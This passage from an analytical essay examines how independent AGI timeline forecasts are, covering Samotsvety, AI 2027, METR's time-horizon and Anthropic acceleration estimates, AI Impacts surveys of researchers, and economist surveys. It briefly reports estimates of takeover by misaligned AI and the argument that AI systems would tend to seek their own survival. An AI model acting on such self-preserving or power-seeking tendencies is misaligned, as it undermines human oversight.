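ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but that doesn't fully explain the difference either. A month before the release, Metaculus users already had a median of 2040 for a demanding definition of AGI, and Cotra had moved to 2040 that summer. Samotsvety was also much more worried than the superforecasters before ChatGPT. In September 2022, 13 of its members gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity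 within a five-year period. These are also different events, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap. ChatGPT may still have contributed to the 31% for 2030.

Time and technical knowledge are harder to rule out as explanations. Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer than the typical superforecaster and understood it better, but nobody measured either. The XPT's AI experts presumably knew more about AI than most superforecasters did, yet their forecasts of 9% by 2030 and 46% by 2050 were still well below Samotsvety's. That is only weak evidence against technical knowledge as the explanation, because there were just five experts. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up put in long hours and hardly changed their view of the risk, which suggests that time alone doesn't explain Samotsvety's higher figures, though FRI had picked people who were hard to persuade.

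The effect of community membership is even harder to isolate, because people who join a community concerned with AI also spend more time learning about it. The right comparison would be between superforecasters inside the network and equally skilled ones outside it. But only about eight of the XPT's 89 superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and only about 30 answered the question about Bostrom. Perhaps three did both, which is too few for that comparison.

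So community, time and knowledge are all still possible causes, and probably acted in combination. Samotsvety's example does show that a good tournament record is compatible with very different dates for AGI.

### Selection among the people who write the arguments

Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, described in a 2023 essay how a community could end up with skewed beliefs about AI risk even if nobody in it reasoned badly. Sempere took the risk seriously but distrusted estimates that put catastrophe close to certain, partly because of selection in who writes and reviews arguments about AI risk.

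Suppose 100 capable people study the case that AI will soon be dangerous, and ten find it convincing. Those ten have a reason to spend years on the subject, writing reports, answering objections and reading one another's drafts. The other 90 go back to their previous work, and few write down why. A newcomer then finds ten careful essays on one side and almost nothing on the other. Expert review doesn't help much, because the people with enough expertise are mostly the same ten. At least half of the outside reviewers of Bio Anchors belonged to the wider network, as we would expect from this kind of self-selection.

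Specialised fields generally attract people who find the subject interesting, and nobody distrusts volcanology for that reason. But volcanologists can correct their mistakes by observing eruptions, while AGI forecasters have not yet had a comparable event against which to correct their dates. Many of the 90 may also have left because the work paid badly or bored them, in which case their silence is not disagreement. The XPT gives some reason to think that real disagreement contributed, since doubters wrote down many objections when FRI paid them to do so.

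Sempere's argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so a reader can't use it to adjust a forecast by a specific number of years. It also applies more to risk than to timelines, because whether a superhuman system would turn on its makers is almost entirely a matter of argument, while timelines depend partly on trends that anyone can measure. But if forecasters all rely on the same measurement of a trend, they will also share any error in it.

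### From Samotsvety to AI 2027

Eli Lifland, another Samotsvety forecaster, later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It is the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Lifland is also the first-named author of the Project's August and November 2026 forecasts. Readers who count Samotsvety and the Project as separate sources should allow for this link, though one shared member doesn't make them a single source.

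The five authors had different median dates for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published in April 2025, and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading it as faster than about 80% of the possible courses of events.

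### The time horizon

Much of the Project's early forecasting relied on one number from METR, the time horizon. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, or estimates it where nobody has been timed, and then has an AI model attempt them. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the human's working time rather than the model's, at which a model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

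The newsletter Understanding AI lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025.

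A forecaster can turn this trend into a timeline by choosing the horizon at which AI could replace human programmers and working out when the trend will reach it. The original AI Futures Model did roughly this. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said the trend, despite its flaws, was the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, because one new model had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

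Cotra, who has since moved to METR, based her prediction for software tasks in 2026 on the same trend. Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, concluded that at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks could reach their ceiling without AGI, the fast growth would soon slow, or AGI was on course for the late 2020s. It also warned that the horizon covers only coding, which AI companies focus on.

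The measurement was becoming less precise just as more people relied on it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explained that METR had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time and about two years at the historical pace. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

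Forecasters who used this measurement shared its errors, but they could still disagree about what it meant. The Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would keep getting faster, and the answer could change the forecast date enormously.

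The Project responded in August by adding two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Its timelines became only slightly shorter. This is mildly reassuring about the time horizon, because a serious error in it might have made it conflict with the new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is another partial check. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. One of the three was METR's time horizon, but another was built only from mathematics benchmarks.

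### One report in November 2026

The Project's forecasts moved much further after METR published a different kind of measurement. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, studying how much the company's AI systems were speeding up its research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

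This estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and not from the time horizon. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

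Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they meant roughly AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single influence on their forecasts.

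The size of the change made sense given their model. They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate to the old rate gives almost the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Forecasters who see something that unlikely should change their dates or their model, and the Project was doing both.

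The update presents several routes to the new date.

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff | Staff's own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks AI performs | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
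| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | The index and, in one version, staff reports | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the six methods that point to 2027 or 2028 draw on the same few kinds of evidence: the capabilities index, the staff's reports and the graph of automated tasks. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. All three kinds of evidence describe one company, Anthropic. If its progress since October 2025 was unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the estimates would be wrong in the same direction. The authors noted that the self-reports might be too optimistic.

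### What outsiders could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

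The index of benchmark scores was public, so outsiders could dispute the estimated 1.9-fold acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), one LessWrong user replotted the index and found that the data also fitted quite well with a single large jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.5, not 1.7.

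Outsiders could do much less to check the 80% figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra wrote that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI had been redacted. She hadn't seen the unredacted report, although she works at METR. Anyone who adopted the figure was therefore deferring to METR. The share matters a great deal to the timelines because a speed-up that comes from AI should grow as AI improves, while one that comes from buying more computers need not.

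Cotra tried to test the estimate by working out what it would require. Progress depends on better algorithms and more computation for training. If algorithms accounted for all of the acceleration, they would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a twofold to threefold gain from labour alone requires four to nine times as much effective labour (the square of the gain). Because new ideas also get harder to find, she settled on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. She thought this matched surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI was speeding them up about 12-fold.

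Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputed both sides of that match. The 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with an emoji. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. That percentage follows if, because large teams lose a lot of effort to coordination, making each person seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people. Tadepalli suspected that few Anthropic researchers would accept the trade.

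Tadepalli also thought the company had probably been buying more computation for experiments, because more productive researchers can use more experiments. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling the growth of that computation speeds up progress 1.24-fold even if AI gives no additional help. That would account for roughly a quarter of the acceleration METR found. This seems a good objection to the 80% figure, though not to the claim that Anthropic had sped up at all.

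### A good measurement or a shared mistake?

Several forecasters reasonably changed their minds because of one METR report. METR had access that none of them had, so ignoring the report to stay independent would have made their forecasts worse. But their agreement afterwards adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Suppose six forecasters each have an estimate that is typically off by 3 years, with independent errors. A new report then gives them all the same second estimate, which is typically off by 1.5 years. Each forecaster can be most accurate by putting 80% of the weight on the new estimate, which cuts their typical error from 3 years to 1.3. Each is right to make this change, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.8, so together they are worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. The average of their new dates is typically off by 1.2 years, which is no better than the average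 of their original dates. A reader who had the six original dates and the report separately could get the error down to about 0.95 years. If the report's estimate were three years too early, it would bring all six forecasts forward by 2.4 years.

The Project's forecasters were never very independent of one another, since they share a model and talk often. More surprisingly, the same METR report also influenced forecasters outside the Project. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson updated strongly towards shorter timelines, taking METR's findings at face value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a running commentary on AI, lists Paul Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). Cotra thought the report pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for their help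 with her post.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano were among the people named most often in the 2022 deference survey. Someone who followed all three that year could hope that their mistakes would partly cancel out. In November 2026, however, a mistake in METR's estimate would have affected all three.

Some evidence suggests that the forecasters weren't simply following one another. The Project had moved its dates both earlier and later over the previous two years, so it doesn't treat every development as a reason for earlier dates. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position after more thought. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

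In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz also questioned why the report had surprised so many people. Anthropic had already published an estimate that its pace had increased by a factor of about 1.7, using fewer internal models, and had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. If most of the evidence was already available, the forecasters changed their estimates together because a trusted organisation had confirmed it. That can still be reasonable, since a company has an interest in making its progress look a certain way and METR took no payment. But the forecasters' trust in METR is evidence about METR's reliability, not a second measurement of Anthropic's progress.

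Another company's data would be a better check. Tadepalli cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computation, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 per researcher. This is far below 12, but it excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, so the total must be higher. Tadepalli also judged Google DeepMind's published results on automating research to be closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Neither result refutes METR, because Anthropic may really be ahead, but these are the only figures here that an error in Anthropic's data could not have affected.

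## Surveys of AI researchers: respondents outside the network, questions from inside it

Thousands of researchers publish at the main AI conferences each year, and few appear to have close ties to the network. If only people in the network expected AGI early, these researchers should give much later dates. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey alone had 2,778 respondents, compared with 80 experts in the XPT, which makes the series the largest test of whether early dates are confined to the network.

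The AI Impacts survey is only a partial test of independence, because AI Impacts is part of the network. The respondents gave the estimates, but AI Impacts decided whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers into a single date.

### How the surveys worked

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. More people answered in the paid group, so the team offered everyone the money, and 15% responded.

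AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find, so nobody had to judge who counted as an expert. This is an advantage over the XPT, where FRI picked the experts.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines have to be feasible but need not be in use. Respondents had to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. HLMI is a harder target than AGI as most forecasters in the network define it, because "every task" includes physical ones such as wiring a house.

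Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Invited | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
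|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 2047 |

AI Impacts published its report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026. According to the full title, the respondents think advanced AI is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that their forecast dates moved earlier again, though the size of the shift isn't clear from the title.

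The 2023 date comes from the 1,714 people who received the HLMI question, so it is a precise estimate of what the average respondent thought, but not an equally precise estimate of when HLMI will arrive. If researchers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 researchers provide as much information as 9.2 independent forecasters, and 1,714 provide as much as 9.9.

### What the network contributed

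Asking experts for a date was already an established idea in the network. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported an earlier poll run from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Respondents gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050. The acknowledgements of the 2023 survey list Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the people the network deferred to most on timelines, along with Carlsmith, MacAskill and Nuño Sempere. They also list people outside the network, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver, without specifying what anyone contributed.

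The people who wrote the questions could have influenced the result most by choosing which answer to headline. The same survey's headline date was 2047, but respondents who were asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, gave 2116. Anyone who quotes only 2047 is choosing the answer closer to the network's own dates. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

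Combining the answers also involved judgement, because an analyst has to choose which curve to fit to each response and how to merge the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and later revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

These problems affect the dates themselves much more than the change between surveys. AI Impacts asked the HLMI question in nearly the same words each time, so a bias in the wording should have shifted the 2022 and 2023 answers in the same direction. It can't easily explain why the 2023 date was 13 years earlier.

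### Thirteen years earlier after one year

The 2022 survey closed in August 2022, and the next opened in October 2023. In between, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, organisations concerned with AI safety published two widely signed open letters, and governments began to discuss regulation. Forecasts from within the network had also been moving earlier. Cotra had already revised hers, and the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that Metaculus's median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

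The timing suggests that the researchers were not simply copying the network. Bio Anchors had been in circulation since 2020 and Karnofsky's summary since 2021, yet the researchers' date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It fell sharply only after the release of ChatGPT, which every respondent could try. The researchers had the technical knowledge to decide that the excitement was unjustified, but on average they moved towards the network's dates. This is some evidence that those dates did not depend on the network's particular outlook.

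But the two groups were both reacting to ChatGPT, which could have misled both if it made AI look closer to human ability than it was. The researchers had also spent 2023 reading news coverage that prominently featured people from the network, and the survey can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of the technology.

The respondents' answers about specific tasks make the 13-year change look less like a careful technical reassessment. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. For a task expected in ten years, a one-year change shortens the wait by a tenth, while the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Someone who had estimated the date of HLMI from progress on individual tasks would probably not have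 moved it so far. The respondents may have become more confident that one system could learn to do everything, which questions about separate tasks would not capture, or they may have picked up a general sense that AI was close.

Respondents' views on what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that HLMI would dramatically accelerate technological progress within two years, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. Such rapid change is central to many of the network's scenarios, including *AI 2027*. If respondents had been adopting the network's whole view of the future, these figures should have risen as their estimated date for HLMI moved earlier.

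### Who chose to answer

Since 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not respond, the results could be misleading if people who expected early dates were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) responds to critics who suspect this kind of bias, mostly in the survey's questions about human extinction, but some of the replies also apply to the dates.

The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients had little reason to expect questions about extinction, though some could have recognised the organisations behind the survey. In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, tried invitations with the names or logos of Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing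 other parts of the invitation.

About 95% of people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. These figures rule out the common suspicion that many sceptics gave up halfway through, but they don't cover people who never opened the email.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. To estimate the largest share of the sample these researchers could make up, she uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

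Suppose all of that 10.3% were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047. For the overall average to be 50%, everyone else must have given an average of about 44%. Removing the people most likely to belong to the network would therefore lower the average probability for 2047 by about six percentage points at most. This test doesn't cover everyone with a milder interest in the subject, but among respondents who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the full sample.

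A Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on AI risk gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors* reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on one version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a median between 40% and 60% and a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, asked before the event began. Self-selection isn't the only explanation for the gap, because the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Still, if the AI Impacts surveys had attracted mainly worried people, their median would probably have been much closer to the Harvard audience's.

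Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. They also expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited.

These checks can't show what the 85% who didn't respond thought. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to cause. If non-respondents in 2023 would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 on average, instead of the respondents' 50%, the figure for everyone would have been about 42%. The checks don't rule out a difference of that size.

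### Researchers are several communities

In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 30 years (roughly 2046), while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within about 74 years (roughly 2090). This 44-year gap is about twice the 20 years between the 2022 survey's date and Cotra's. Grace and colleagues found that the Asia-educated group gave significantly earlier dates in all three surveys up to 2023, although by then the difference from all other respondents combined was only 11 years.

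Nobody has established why the groups' dates differ. The groups may do different research, expect governments and companies to pursue AI at different speeds, or interpret the question differently. People with the same profession and access to the same papers gave very different dates depending on where they had studied, so an average of the whole field partly reflects who is in the sample. But the makeup of the sample doesn't account for the change between 2022 and 2023. Even if the share of Asia-educated respondents had risen by 20 percentage points, an 11-year gap between the groups would have brought the overall date forward by only about two years.

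Researchers educated in North America gave later dates for HLMI than those educated in Asia. If exposure to the network were the main reason researchers expected early HLMI, the North American group should have given the earliest dates, because the network's main institutions have been in California and Oxford and its forums are in English. This evidence is indirect, since many people who studied in Asia now work in the United States, and nobody measured which forecasts the respondents had read.

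Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives another reason to doubt that the network shaped most researchers' opinions. The respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic AI safety argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field treated this unfamiliarity as a communication problem, but it also suggests that many researchers had formed their views without reading much of the network's work. They could still have picked up a predicted date from the news without hearing the arguments behind it.

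Where researchers work also seems to matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, others at universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers' views deserve attention because they can see unreleased systems, but they also work with colleagues who have bet their careers on rapid progress. The division is suggestive at most, since there were only 25 interviews and the interviewers picked the participants.

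Academics also have habits in common. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that the field became wary of long-range speculation after the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had damaged its reputation. Academics preferred rigorous results in the present to the very abstract frameworks that futurists relied on. This shared caution could make many academics' timeline estimates too late.

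### Surveys by other teams

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group of researchers very different questions in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, the University College London team emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The team offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 8% in China.

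O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named an existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Most (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that a few powerful voices have made the public debate more extreme than researchers' own views.

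The British survey conflicts with the AI Impacts surveys less than it seems to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible harms, the spread of false information also came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. The network's questions drew attention to extinction, while the British team's question left respondents to raise it themselves. More important for timelines, the British survey concentrated on attitudes instead of predictions, so it can't confirm or contradict the 2047 estimate.

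O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey was wrong to ask for predictions. They argue that it treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its probabilities hid how varied and uncertain their opinions were. The objection has some force, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone good at forecasting the next 25 years. Grace and colleagues concede this, and they do report how widely the answers varied. AI Impacts replies that every policy on AI already rests on a guess about its future, so it is better to use the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it doesn't make the forecasts reliable.

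The two teams also dispute the quality of each other's samples. AI Impacts gives the British survey's response rate as 4%, against 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures for the British survey fit the published counts, since 7,595 people (7.6% of those emailed) started it and 4,260 responses (4.3%) were analysed. The lower figure is closer to what most readers would understand by a response rate. AI Impacts also paid respondents and compared them with people who hadn't responded, so its survey is probably more representative, despite its smaller sample.

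O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Bio Anchors and the forecasts based on METR's time horizon depend heavily on current trends continuing. Many researchers who expect HLMI within decades may therefore have a different route in mind, which would make their dates more independent of the network's. Alternatively, the society's members may expect HLMI later than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

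*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The questions differ too much for the two percentages to show a trend. A preference for slowing down is also not a forecast. Someone could want a pause because they expect AGI in 2028, or because they dislike what current systems do to schools and elections.

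### How far the researchers' dates are independent

By 2023, people outside the network were clearly giving early dates too. The researchers' estimate of 2047 was seven years later than Cotra's 2040 and four years later than Samotsvety's 2043, although HLMI is a harder milestone than Samotsvety's AGI. Bias in the responses would have to be implausibly large to explain this agreement. But the survey didn't record what respondents had read or whom they trusted, so it can't show how many of them had worked out a date for themselves.

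The best evidence of independence comes from the earlier surveys, when the researchers and the network agreed less. In the summer of 2022, the researchers' date was 2060 while Cotra was moving hers to 2040, so they evidently weren't taking theirs from her. The 352 people who answered in 2016 did so four years before Bio Anchors existed. Their date was 2061, and Karnofsky drew on it for his own similar date.

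## Economists and bond markets: groups with few ties to the network

Economists and bond investors have less reason than AI researchers to share the network's outlook. Economists mostly study long records of growth, wages and the spread of earlier technologies, and bond investors lose money if they misjudge the coming decades. But neither group is usually asked when advanced AI will arrive, so their views have to be inferred from the effects economists expect AI to have on the economy and the interest rates bond investors accept.

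### The 2026 survey of economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The team came from FRI, the Chicago Fed, Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Most of the economists studied growth and technology, and about a third worked on AI. They earned $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted finished it.

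The team described three levels of AI ability and asked how likely each was to best describe AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis could drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone had put it to use.

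The table gives each group's median answers. Growth means average yearly growth of the US economy.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38% | 50% | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 30% | 50% | 15% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 46% | 10% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 30% | 45% | 19% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

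The economists were only slightly more sceptical than the AI experts about rapid progress. A monthly expert panel that answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress somewhat higher odds.

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, above the median of 10% because a few people gave large figures. If the yearly chance stayed constant after 2030, the average would imply a 50% chance by about 2049, close to the 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median would imply the late 2050s. This extrapolation is crude, and the two surveys defined the milestone differently, but it gives no sign that economists expect capable AI much later than AI researchers do.

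Some of the economists may have underestimated what AI could already do. By the time the survey closed, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon was close to the programming ability in the slow scenario. Respondents who favoured that scenario may have been thinking of robots, or of the requirement that AI be as reliable as a person.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreements about AI and growth are mostly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts.

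Their method works like a draw in three stages. Pick a scenario, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers plausible in that scenario. Repeated draws would give different growth rates for four reasons. For growth in 2025–29, the shares were:

| Reason the growth rates differ | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
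| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The standard deviation of all the draws was 1.49 percentage points. Disagreement about AI's effects typically shifts an economist's expected growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, while disagreement about the odds of rapid progress shifts it by less than 0.1. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do.

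The conclusion is right about growth forecasts, but the 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about timing. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. That gap hardly affects their growth forecasts because most of them think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If they expected it to raise growth to 30% a year, the same gap would change expected growth by almost four points.

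The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over how likely each one is as disagreement about economic effects. Judging by the economists' median answers, this accounts for perhaps one or two of the 16 percentage points. The authors acknowledge that respondents could also have imagined different AI systems under the same label.

The figures above compare economists with one another, and pooling them with the AI experts hardly changes the result. Swapping the two groups' answers compares them more directly. Weighting the median economist's growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives growth of about 2.6% in 2045–49. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead raises this to 2.7%, while keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI experts' growth forecasts raises it to 3.6%.

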